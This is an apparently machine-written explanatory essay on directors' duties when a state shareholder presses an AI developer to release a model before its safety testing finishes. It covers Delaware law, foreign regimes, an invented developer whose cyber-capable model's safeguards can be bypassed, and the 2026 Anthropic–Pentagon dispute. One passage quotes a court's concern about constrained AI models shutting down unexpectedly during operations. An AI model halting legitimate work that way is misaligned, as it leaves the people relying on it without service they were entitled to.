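# How directors should weigh conflicting duties when a state shareholder demands faster deployment

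## State shareholders, AI developers and what directors owe

A state shareholder is a government, ministry, state fund or state-owned company that holds shares in a company. States have owned railways, airlines, banks and power stations for well over a century, and by 2026 some also own small stakes in the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Such a shareholder may want a new model released sooner than the developer's own safety tests support, perhaps because its army or industries could use the model, or because a rival country is close behind. The directors, whom shareholders elect to run the company, must decide. They owe their duties to the company and to all its shareholders. The state is only one of these, though it is usually the one most able to harm the company if the directors refuse.

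Delaware law answers most questions about what directors owe. The law of the place of incorporation governs directors' duties, and many US companies incorporate in Delaware even when their offices are elsewhere (Anthropic's are in San Francisco).

### Kinds of state shareholder

A state with more than half the votes is a majority owner and can ordinarily elect the whole board. A large minority holder has less than half the votes but enough to matter, say a fifth or more. The other shareholders could defeat it by voting together, but they seldom do because small investors often don't vote, so a holding of 35 or 40% can be enough to win. A shareholder of this size usually wants board seats, and a director whom a particular shareholder puts on the board is called a nominee director.

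A passive shareholder typically owns a few percent of a company, nominates no directors and waits for the shares to rise. The US government has recently been acquiring stakes of about this size, including roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel. In May 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum computing companies $2.013 billion in grants in exchange for shares, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). One of the nine, the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, would reportedly give the government a stake of about 1%.

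A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. It can be a passive shareholder in one company and the majority owner of another. Professional managers normally run these funds to earn a return, and a manager who cares only about the return wants much the same things as any other investor, including that the company not cause a disaster. A ministry that holds shares directly may have different aims. How far a fund's managers can ignore the government that appoints them varies from country to country, so a director can't infer their independence just from knowing that the shareholder is a sovereign wealth fund.

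A state differs from other large owners in the powers it has beyond its shares. A pension fund that dislikes a board's decision can vote against the directors, sell its shares or sue. A state can do all of that, and it also regulates the company, buys from it, funds it and can prosecute it.

In 2026 the US government used several of these powers against Anthropic, although it owned none of the company's shares. The Commerce Department imposed sweeping export controls on Anthropic, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Axios (2026) noted that the government normally reserves such treatment for foreign adversaries. President Trump told Axios in June that he had come to see the company as a national security threat, though relations had since improved. Fortune described an order to suspend two newly released models, Fable and Mythos. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed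 Government Stake in Firm* (2026) seems to describe the same episode. It reported that the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models over worries about their safeguards and lifted them within the month.

A state can also influence an AI developer as a customer. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026. The emirate's government is using OpenAI's models to help officials check permit applications against its rules, starting with food imports, and its sovereign investor, Mubadala, will use them to analyse investments. These contracts give Abu Dhabi no shares, but a state that was both a shareholder and a customer on this scale would have two ways to reward a cooperative board.

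In September, a reporter asked Trump about OpenAI agents that had reportedly breached federal websites. He answered that the companies "could have penalties that are not going to be acceptable to them" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). When a minister telephones a board to ask for an earlier release date, the directors will already have thought of the risk of prosecution, even if the minister doesn't mention it.

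### Stakes held and stakes discussed

The government stakes in AI companies that existed in 2026 belonged to foreign states, although much of that year's discussion of government ownership concerned stakes that did not exist. The best-documented stakes are in Anthropic, whose backers include sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi (Fortune, 2026). Singapore's fund, GIC, announced in February that it had led a $30 billion investment round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and in May it was one of six co-leaders of the next round (GIC, 2026). Zawya reported that the Qatar Investment Authority had invested in three consecutive rounds, the first in September 2025 and the latest being the May round, which raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

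These holdings are probably small. Several investors split the shares in each round, and together they bought about 6.7% of the company in the latest round ($65 billion out of $965 billion) and about 7.9% in February's.

A Gulf fund could ask Anthropic to release a model faster, but it could not outvote the founders if they refused. Anthropic applied in October to list its shares on Nasdaq. Under the structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic will elect a majority of the board.

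US government stakes in AI companies have so far only been discussed. On June 5, 2026, reporters on Air Force One asked Trump whether the government might take such stakes. He spoke of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" and said that a partnership of this kind "would be a beautiful thing", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One, 6.5.26* (2026). Deutscher recounted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already spent over a year discussing with officials a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund and households would receive some of the profit.

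Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that people in the industry had in mind a stake of 1 to 5%. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted 50%, which the companies would pay in stock as a one-time tax. Both proposals share the slogan of public ownership, but the difference in size matters to a director because the smaller stake would make the state a passive holder, while the larger would bring it to the edge of majority ownership. It also matters who would vote the shares. One possibility under discussion was to put them into individual investment accounts for American households, which might leave the government with no votes.

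In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake. A person familiar with the matter described the conversations as very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and OpenAI hoped that other developers would give up similar stakes. According to PYMNTS, a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, and both later denied any such talks. This is slightly at odds with Trump's remark in June that he had "spoken with all of them". Perhaps he had raised the general idea with Anthropic but had not discussed its own shares.

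In a TIME interview held on September 28 and published on October 1, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that," in Stan's account. No deal had followed by early December. The government got its Intel shares under a statute on chip manufacturing, and Axios judged that a deal with the AI companies would likely need an act of Congress. The government has invested in nearly a dozen companies since Trump returned to office, the Miami Herald reported, but how it would acquire shares in AI companies remained unclear.

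The governments that own shares in Anthropic have little say over when it releases a model. The US government has a great deal of say but owns no shares, so taking a stake would add a financial interest to its influence. Axios noted in July that a government with 5% of OpenAI would have a vested interest when it weighed whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) puts a 2% holding in a company worth $3 trillion at $60 billion, and the holding's value would rise with the company's.

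It is unclear how much a federal stake would change. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, and officials seem unlikely to approve a model they thought dangerous to raise the value of one asset. In 2026 the government also mostly slowed releases. In July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, through a process that Altman called less than "optimal". But a state might want speed for reasons other than money. Trump told reporters in June that the United States was leading China in AI and meant to stay ahead, and a government with that aim could press for faster deployment even if it owned no shares. A stake would let it press as a shareholder too.

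Directors will find it harder to refuse a state shareholder if their company handed over the shares in the hope of gentler treatment, because refusing could put that treatment at risk. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a public relations stunt or a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggested that the developers may want insurance against regulation, among other things.

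### What directors owe

Under Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. Shareholders elect the directors and must approve some major transactions, but ordinary business decisions, which would include when to release a product, belong to the board. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains the two duties directors owe when making these decisions.

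The duty of care concerns how directors decide. They must inform themselves and deliberate properly before they act. Nobody expects them to read everything, only what is material to the decision, but they have to read it critically and not simply accept what management puts in front of them. If the decision ends up in court, the judge will ask:

- how much time the directors had with the information
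- what they looked at, and how hard they questioned it
- whether they took expert financial or legal advice

Under Delaware law, a director breaches the duty of care only through gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful person in that position would do. A company's charter can also exempt directors from paying damages for breaching this duty.

The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and all its shareholders, not for themselves or for one shareholder. They may not have the company break the law for profit, however large. They must also make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for complying with applicable laws and to check that senior managers follow those policies. A company's charter cannot excuse directors from damages for disloyalty.

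That last difference matters a lot when a state is pressuring the board. If the charter has the protective clause, a director who approves a risky release after barely glancing at the test results will probably never pay anything. But the clause doesn't protect a director who reads every page, believes the release is bad for the company, and approves it anyway because the government asked, since that is a question of loyalty.

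For directors who meet both duties, Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule, a presumption under which courts let stand a decision that informed, unconflicted directors made in good faith, even if it turns out to have been unwise. The rule would protect a board that waited and lost customers to a competitor, as well as one that released a lawful product and regretted it. It requires that a majority of the directors had no conflicting interest. If a majority did, a court will generally apply a much stricter review called entire fairness, in which those who made the decision must show that both the process and the outcome were fair.

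A nominee director owes the same duties as any other director, and owes them to the company and its shareholders as a whole. A state nominee may share the government's view that speed matters, argue for it, and vote for an early release if they honestly believe it is best for the company, but they breach their duties if they vote for it because the ministry wants it. The two votes look identical from the outside, which is one reason courts care so much about a director's ties.

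Some AI developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. When a release might harm outsiders, directors of a public benefit corporation have more to weigh than other directors do, but they have no more reason to put one shareholder's wishes first.

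### An invented company

An imaginary AI developer, Halvern, serves here as a test case for the law. It is incorporated in Delaware, listed on a stock exchange and worth $10 billion. A government holds 40% of the votes and nominated three of the nine directors, who would need two more votes to pass a board resolution. It is open to argument whether the government nonetheless has control of Halvern in the legal sense.

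Halvern has a new model ready that is good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, a skill equally useful to a bank checking its own systems and to a criminal breaking into them. To guard against misuse for cyberattacks, Halvern has trained the model to refuse requests for help with an attack, and it filters what users type and what the model sends back.

The safety team has found that a user can get around these safeguards. This is a safety finding, meaning a result from internal testing that shows a model has a dangerous ability or that its safeguards fail. The failure matters because the model has the dangerous ability the safeguards are meant to block. If the model could barely write working code, the failure would be little more than embarrassing.

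Developers often publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance which test results require which safeguards before release. For example, a developer might commit not to release a model that can substantially help with a serious cyberattack until skilled testers have tried and failed to break its safeguards. Developers write these rules early so that they set the standard before they know which product it will delay or who will ask them to drop it.

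Halvern's safety team asks for eight weeks. The state wants the model released now.

The two sides disagree about timing, and nobody at Halvern is proposing to shelve the model. The state may have a good reason for its hurry, and may even know something about a foreign rival that the board does not. But the gains it has in mind may be ones that only a state can enjoy, such as a stronger military or a lead over another country. A gain from a decision that goes to one shareholder and not the others is an unshared benefit. The investors who hold the other 60% of the votes would get none of it, but they would bear their part of the loss in Halvern's value if criminals used the model to attack a hospital or a bank in week three. All nine directors owe these investors the same duties that they owe the state.

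## Establishing what right the state has to make the demand

Suppose a minister telephones Halvern's chair and asks the company to release the model now. Such a call seldom makes clear whether the minister is speaking only for a shareholder or holds a power under a statute or a contract. The directors need to find this out before they argue about the safety finding, because the board can refuse a shareholder's request, but the company may have to comply if the minister holds such a power.

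Governments often deal with a company in several roles at once. Ploszek and Sanchez (2026), in *M&A, Activism and Corporate Governance*, count 16 deals since the start of 2025 in which the US government invested or promised a total of $20.9 billion for direct stakes in companies. Many of the deals combined shares with loans, price support or purchase contracts. The two lawyers advise companies to establish at the outset whether the government is acting as investor, lender, customer, regulator or some mixture. The advice also applies to a board that receives a demand years later, from an official who may not have considered which role the government is acting in.

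| Source of the demand | Does it bind the company? | Who may give it | What the board should ask for in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shareholder's wish | No | Whoever has authority to speak for the holder of the shares | The request, the reasons for it, and confirmation that it rests on no legal power |
| Advice from a nominee director | No; it is one director's opinion | The director, at a board meeting | The director's reasons, and whether a ministry supplied them |
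| A contractual consent right | Yes, within its terms, though it usually allows the state only to block | The party named in the contract | The clause, and a formal notice under it |
| A golden share | Yes, on the matters listed in the charter | The office named in the charter | The charter provision, and a signed notice using it |
| A statutory direction | Yes, if the statute covers the demand and the official follows its procedure | The minister or agency named in the statute | The signed order, the section it relies on, and its exact scope |
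| A regulator's order | Yes, until the regulator or a court lifts it | The regulator, within its remit | The order, its legal basis, the deadline and the route of appeal |
| A customer's condition | Only if the company has agreed to it | The official with authority to sign the contract | The proposed term, and what the customer will do if the company declines |

An official who has a legal power can easily cite it, so a refusal to put the demand in writing is some evidence that the official has no such power. Directors also have reason to check which ministry holds the power, since the ministry that wants the model may not be the one that holds the shares. A defence minister can't use a consent right that belongs to the finance ministry.

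Halvern has signed no contract that gives the state a say over releases, and nobody has issued an order. The minister's call therefore expressed only a shareholder's wish. The three state nominees can repeat that wish at a board meeting, and all three may vote for it, but raising it there gives it no more legal force.

### What Delaware boards control and what they can sign away

Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, gives a shareholder no general power to order a release, whether it holds 40% of the votes or 90%. A majority shareholder can usually replace directors who refuse, but the decision belongs to those directors until it does.

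The charter can change this. It can transfer some of the board's powers to another person, and the matching duties go with them. A state with a charter right to set release dates would therefore seem to take on a director's duties when it set one, which may be a reason for governments not to ask for such a right. A charter can also give some directors more votes than others, so directors should check it before assuming that each of them has one vote. If each of Halvern's three state nominees had two votes, they would hold six of the board's twelve and need only one more to pass a resolution.

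A contract can also limit the board. Delaware's legislature made this much easier in 2024 when it added section 122(18) to the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*. "Notwithstanding § 141(a)", a company may now make a contract with a current or future shareholder in which it agrees to:

- refrain from particular actions
- obtain someone's consent before it takes them
- take particular actions, or have its board take them

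The board decides the minimum the company must receive in exchange, which can be as little as the shareholder's promise to do or not do something. A court will not enforce a term that conflicts with the charter, or one that Delaware law would forbid even in a charter. For any other term, the shareholder has the usual remedies for breach of contract.

The legislature was reacting to a case about Moelis & Company, an investment bank that had given its founder, Ken Moelis, the right to approve or block a long list of board decisions. In February 2024 Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, held that many of these rights took away powers that section 141(a) reserves to the board. In Laster's view they were void, meaning they were invalid from the start and could not be made valid later.

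The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision on January 20, 2026. The court reasoned that the company could lawfully have put the same rights in its charter (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The agreement was therefore at worst voidable, meaning it stood unless someone challenged it successfully and in time. The shareholder who sued had waited nine years, which was too long. The court did not decide whether the consent rights violated section 141(a). It also did not apply section 122(18), which does not cover lawsuits already pending when it took effect.

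A state's consent right will therefore usually survive a challenge. Section 122(18) covers most agreements that were not in litigation in 2024, and a challenge to an older one may come too late. But directors can still breach their duty of loyalty by signing a contract that the company has the power to sign, for instance if they promise a government early releases in return for favours to themselves.

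*Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026) describes such an agreement. The founders of Goosehead, an insurance business, could veto mergers, large share issues and new lines of business, and could name a majority of the board's nominees. They kept these rights as long as they owned at least 10% of the shares, even after they had sold enough to lose their majority of the votes. Under a contract with the same threshold, a state could sell three-quarters of its 40% holding in Halvern and keep all its vetoes.

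These vetoes let Goosehead's founders block board action but not compel it, so a similar right would give little direct help to a state that wants a faster release. The state would need a promise from the company to release models on certain terms. Section 122(18) also permits such a promise, though a board would be unwise to give one. The state could still use a veto as leverage. If Halvern needed to raise money, the state could refuse to approve the share issue until the model was released. It would then be using a real right to obtain something that right does not cover. The directors should recognise this as a bargain that they can accept or reject.

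Officials may also point to section 122(12), which lets a company carry on any lawful business that its board finds to be "in aid of governmental authority". This doesn't help them much, because the board makes the finding, and the section permits the company to assist a government but doesn't require it to.

### Golden shares and statutory directions

A golden share is a single share, or a tiny class of shares, that carries special rights over particular decisions. The US government received one from U.S. Steel in June 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production abroad or, in many cases, close a plant.

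That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary had told the company the government would use its golden share to block the plan. The government changed a decision about how to run one factory without holding an ordinary stake in the company's profits. A golden share in an AI developer could cover where the developer keeps its models or who it may sell them to. Like Goosehead's vetoes, it would normally be a power to block decisions. The directors should check whether the list includes the exact matter at issue, since a right over plant closures does not extend to product launches.

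A statutory direction is an order that an official gives under an act of the legislature, whether or not the state owns shares in the company. The main American example is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to require companies to accept government contracts needed for national defence and to fill them ahead of other orders. It is unsettled whether the president could use it to make a developer supply a model without its safeguards. An order to release a model to the public seems even further from what Congress intended, because the government would not be the buyer.

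The Defense Production Act protects companies that comply with a formal order from liability for resulting damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A company that gives in to a telephone call has no such protection. So if a minister says that the government could always use its statutory powers, a director can reasonably ask it to use them.

### British, German and Chinese answers

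In the United Kingdom, shareholders can often give the board binding instructions. The model articles, the default constitution for British companies, let them direct the board to take a specified action by special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes cast. A state with 40% of the shares could pass one on its own votes only if holders of no more than about 13% voted against. That would require most of Halvern's other investors not to vote.

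Shareholders cannot direct the board with a smaller majority than the articles require. In *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate v Cuninghame* in 1906, about 55% of the votes favoured selling the company's business, but the directors refused. The Court of Appeal sided with the directors because the articles required a three-quarters majority. Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 now obliges directors to exercise independent judgment, but they do not breach it by following the company's constitution or an agreement that the company has properly made. A British director would have to take very seriously a valid special resolution to release the model, but could give a minister's letter the same weight as letters from other shareholders.

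German law protects managers of a stock corporation more strongly. The management board runs the company on its own responsibility, and the shareholders' meeting may decide a management question only if the management board asks it to. A separate supervisory board appoints the managers and can require its approval for certain kinds of transaction, but it may not run the business. A state shareholder with 60% of the votes therefore could not order a release.

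The state could get the power to direct the company through a control agreement, a contract that puts one company under another's direction. Shareholders holding three-quarters of the capital represented at the meeting must approve the agreement, and the controlling party must cover the company's annual losses. The state's power also depends heavily on the company's legal form. Many smaller German firms are limited liability companies (GmbHs), whose shareholders can instruct the managers without such an agreement. A developer that expects a state investor would therefore have good reason to become a stock corporation first.

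In China, the state can gain influence over a private technology company with a very small holding. Under an arrangement called a special management share, a state-backed investor typically takes a stake of about 1% in an operating subsidiary and receives a board seat or a say over content. China's 2017 rules on internet news services provided for such shares. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors.

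That stake gives the state much more power than the shareholder register shows. The state appoints a director who has one vote in three, and the officials behind the appointment may also decide whether the subsidiary keeps its licences. A Delaware company could give a state similar rights by charter and contract, but its board would have to agree to them and could ask for something in return.

### The Intel agreement

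The US government's 2025 agreement with Intel is an example of a state choosing to take a large stake with little formal power. On August 22, Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each, for a total of about $8.9 billion. The price was about 17% below that day's close of $24.80. The government paid with money it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over: $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 statute on chip manufacturing, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military.

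The government took no board seat, governance rights or information rights at Intel. It also promised to vote with the board on matters that need shareholder approval, "with limited exceptions". If the commerce secretary asked Intel to launch a chip sooner, the request would be a shareholder's wish. The secretary could not back it up by voting for rival directors, because the government would vote its 9.9% stake for the directors who had refused, even in a close election.

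Those three words about exceptions need care in any similar deal. An exception for mergers would hardly affect a dispute about release dates, but one for anything that touches national security could cover nearly every important vote at an AI developer, and the official who wanted to use it would probably also decide whether it applied. Halvern's directors would want an exhaustive list of exceptions.

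Intel also gave the government a five-year warrant, which is a right to buy a further 5% of the company at $20 a share. The government can use it only if Intel's stake in its contract manufacturing business falls below 51%. If the shares are worth much more than $20 at the time, selling that business will cost the other shareholders money, so the warrant gives the board a reason not to sell, even though no clause forbids a sale. A state could design a similar penalty for late releases without seeking voting rights.

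The agreement restrains the government only as a shareholder. Intel acknowledged this in a securities filing a few days later, warning that the government's powers over laws and regulations might keep the company from pursuing transactions that would benefit investors. The deal has since led to a lawsuit.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a government can apply to a company without owning any shares in it. The dispute was over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, not over when Anthropic would release it. But Anthropic, like Halvern, based its objection on its own view of what its model could safely do.

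In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the nature of the demand changed over five months. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the company's training and testing did not support safe use in either. Up to this point the department was a customer asking for a contract term, and Anthropic was free to decline. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

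On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives and gave them until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If they refused, he said, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government business, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. In one meeting Hegseth spoke as a customer, as an official with power over military suppliers, and as someone who might invoke a statute. None of this bound Anthropic yet, because he had issued no order. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later gave the court an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute, which suggests it helps to have a witness present who takes notes.

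Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Several agencies carried out the president's order within hours.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a hearing beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also thought the threats were inconsistent, since a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and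 a danger to it. The day after the department finalised the designation, one of its under secretaries wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin struck down that designation along with the wider bans.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation that Lin had accepted a month earlier.

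Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to reconsider, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). The full court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse (2026) discussed the request in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts under the law that the appeals court considered, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company.

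The department has a respectable case. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that an army cannot plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Thayer accepted that a company may decline the government's business, and Lin accepted that the department may choose another supplier. The two courts disagree on the remaining question of how far the government can go beyond switching suppliers.

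A board could win this argument in court and still lose a lot of money while it waited. Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against the estimate. Lin suspended the measures before her within weeks, but the appeals court declined in April to suspend the other designation. That court described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to a single company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Directors who refuse a government's demand should budget for a period in which its orders remain in force, even if they think the orders are unlawful.

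### Terms to agree before any dispute

A company has the most bargaining power over a state investor before it issues the shares. Three terms agreed at that stage would have settled much of what Halvern's directors now have to work out under pressure.

**Release decisions belong to the board.** The agreement should provide that the board alone decides whether, when and to whom the company releases a model, and that the state's consent rights do not cover these decisions. It is safer to put this in the charter than in a contract, because a later contract that conflicts with the charter is unenforceable. However, under section 122(18), a contract does not conflict with the charter merely because it restricts a power the charter gives the board. A charter clause saying only that "the board shall decide on releases" would therefore probably not stop a future board from promising the state a release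 date. The charter should forbid the company to make such promises.

If the state insists on some rights over releases, the directors should at least ask for a fiduciary out, a clause that frees the board from the contract when its duties require it. Goosehead's settlement contained one, but it applied only where the board could "reasonably determine" that it had to act without the founders' consent to comply with its duties. Laster pointed out that the founders could go to court over whether a determination was reasonable. Halvern would do better with a clause that depended on the board's good faith and covered refusals to act as well as actions.

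The state and the company can agree on one channel for the state's requests as a shareholder. The state names one office to make them, and the company names one recipient, perhaps the chair or the company secretary. The board can then treat a call from any other official as not being a shareholder request. This would make it harder for an official to pass off a wish as a formal demand, though no shareholder agreement could stop a president from posting on social media or a regulator from issuing an order.

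Under a system of published directions, a state that wants the company to do something the board would not otherwise do must give the direction in writing, and the company publishes it. New Zealand has worked roughly this way since its State-Owned Enterprises Act of 1986. Ministers who want to change a state company's formal statement of objectives must consult its board, give written notice and put the notice before parliament. If the government wants a service the company would not provide commercially, it must make an agreement with the company and pay for the service.

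Publication is valuable mainly because it discourages demands that a minister would not want to defend. An AI developer would need to withhold some details. Halvern, for example, can disclose that the state asked for an earlier release without explaining how to get around the model's safeguards. A government will also want to keep some military reasons secret. The company could disclose immediately that it received such a direction, and when, and publish the reasons later, though a government with no limits on what it can classify may keep a lot secret.

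All three terms are hard to enforce. Ploszek and Sanchez warn that ordinary contractual remedies are less useful against a government, and suggest building incentives into the structure of the deal. Halvern could, for example, make the state's right to nominate directors lapse if the state breaks the agreement on channels, so that the company wouldn't have to sue.

Directors can check these terms against the *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*, revised in 2024 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The guidelines are not binding, and they concern companies that a state owns or controls. They would apply to Halvern if the state's 40% stake amounts to control, but would hardly apply to Intel. Still, a government that had signed up to the guidelines would find it awkward to reject terms that reflect its own commitments.

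Reserving release decisions to the board is clearly consistent with the guidelines, under which governments should give such companies full operational autonomy and respect their boards' independence. A single channel for the state's demands follows the advice to concentrate the state's ownership role in one body and keep it separate from regulation. Publishing those demands is consistent with the principle that a government should not redefine a company's objectives without transparency.

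The single private channel between the chair and the ministry could easily let the state learn about a safety finding before the other shareholders do. The OECD wants all shareholders to have equal access to company information, so the agreement should let the ministry send requests through the channel but allow the company to send back only what it is willing to tell everyone.

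## Deciding whether the state controls the company and which directors are conflicted

A minister's wish does not bind Halvern's board, but it can affect how closely a court examines what the board did. If the state controls Halvern and would gain something from an early release that the other shareholders would not, the directors may have to prove that the release was fair. Otherwise the business judgment rule will probably protect them. Most of the tests are in section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute, which the legislature rewrote in March 2025.

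### Three routes to control

Under section 144(e)(2) of the Delaware Code, a shareholder controls a company if it does any one of these:

- holds a majority of the votes in elections of directors
- has a right, by contract or otherwise, to have people of its own choosing elected to a majority of the board
- holds at least one-third of the votes and also has "power to exercise managerial authority" over the business, so that its power is equivalent to a majority holder's

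A shareholder's votes count together with those of its "affiliates and associates". A finance ministry with 25% and a state pension fund with 10% could therefore cross the one-third threshold together, though the fund's managers might object that they take no orders from the ministry. Section 144 does not define "affiliates". It also does not define "person", and a government might argue that it is not a person under the statute. Shareholders who do not individually control a company can also form a control group by agreement. A state with 20% and a founder with 35% would probably form such a group if they agreed to vote together.

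Managerial authority is the hardest part to apply because section 144 doesn't define that phrase either. Noreuil, Massengill and Stanger, in *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law*, expect courts to rely on older cases about minority holders. The signs listed in the guide include approval rights over company policy, business ties with individual directors, deference from the board, and leverage as a key customer or supplier. A state could easily show several of these. Its regulatory powers fit less well, since a licensing agency has the same power over companies in which the state owns no stake. But if officials threatened to take away a licence so that they could choose Halvern's chief executive, they would be managing the company in any ordinary sense.

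### Holdings of 9.9%, 40% and 51%

A state with 9.9% of the votes does not control the company under section 144 unless a contract lets it choose most of the board. This is true even if the state is the largest shareholder, as the US government became at Intel with a stake of that size, according to *Congrats, You've Got a Powerful New Shareholder* (2025).

Kahan and Rock (2025), in *What Newly Amended DGCL §144 Says (and Does Not Say)*, argued that the new definition of a controlling shareholder applies only to section 144 itself and leaves older case law in place. Before 2025, Delaware judges decided control case by case. They found that Elon Musk controlled Tesla for some purposes with 21.9% of the votes, while Larry Ellison did not control Oracle with 28.8%. If Kahan and Rock are right, a state with 9.9% that dictated one decision might be a controlling shareholder for that decision.

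Mirvis (2025), in *SB 21's § 144 and Controlling Stockholders*, replied that this would treat small holders more harshly than large ones, because only the large ones could use the easier approvals in section 144. Mirvis also pointed to section 144(d)(4), under which only someone who meets the statutory test counts as a controlling shareholder. Mirvis is of counsel at the law firm that defended the statute for Delaware's governor, but the point about the text is good. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) saw some sympathy for it in the Delaware Supreme Court, which did not have to settle the question.

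When the state holds 9.9% of a company, conflicts are more likely to come from directors who fear the government or want something from it. The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026) describes how an Intel shareholder has raised this concern about the company's sale of shares to the government.

Halvern's 40% state shareholder is much harder to classify. Its stake exceeds the one-third threshold and would probably win it a contested election, but that meets only half of the test. The state has three of nine directors, no contractual veto and no part in running the business. Delaware courts have said the older test for control by a minority holder "is not an easy one to satisfy", and Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Parses 'Control' as Musk, SB 21 Appeals Loom* (2025) reported a ruling that an investor with 41% lacked control over a transaction.

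So the state probably does not control Halvern. The answer would be different if ministry officials had been approving budgets, or if the six other directors had given in every time the ministry called. The board therefore has a reason to be careful about how it agrees to the ministry's demands, because each time it gives in without reasons of its own, it supplies evidence that the state controls the company.

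A state with 51% of the votes controls the company even if no official has ever contacted it. The state's power to replace directors is weaker if the company elects its board in staggered classes, because such a company can normally require shareholders to have cause for removing a director.

### Whether a release date can benefit the state alone

Strict review requires a controlling shareholder transaction as well as control. Under section 144(e)(3), this can be an act or transaction between the company and its controlling shareholder, such as a contract to supply the model to the state's army. It can also be one from which the controlling shareholder "receives a financial or other benefit not shared with the corporation's stockholders generally". A launch to the general public is not a deal with the state, so it would count only under the second definition.

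No Delaware court appears to have decided whether speeding up a product release can do so. The first rulings to apply the new section 144 concerned a merger and a founder's pay.

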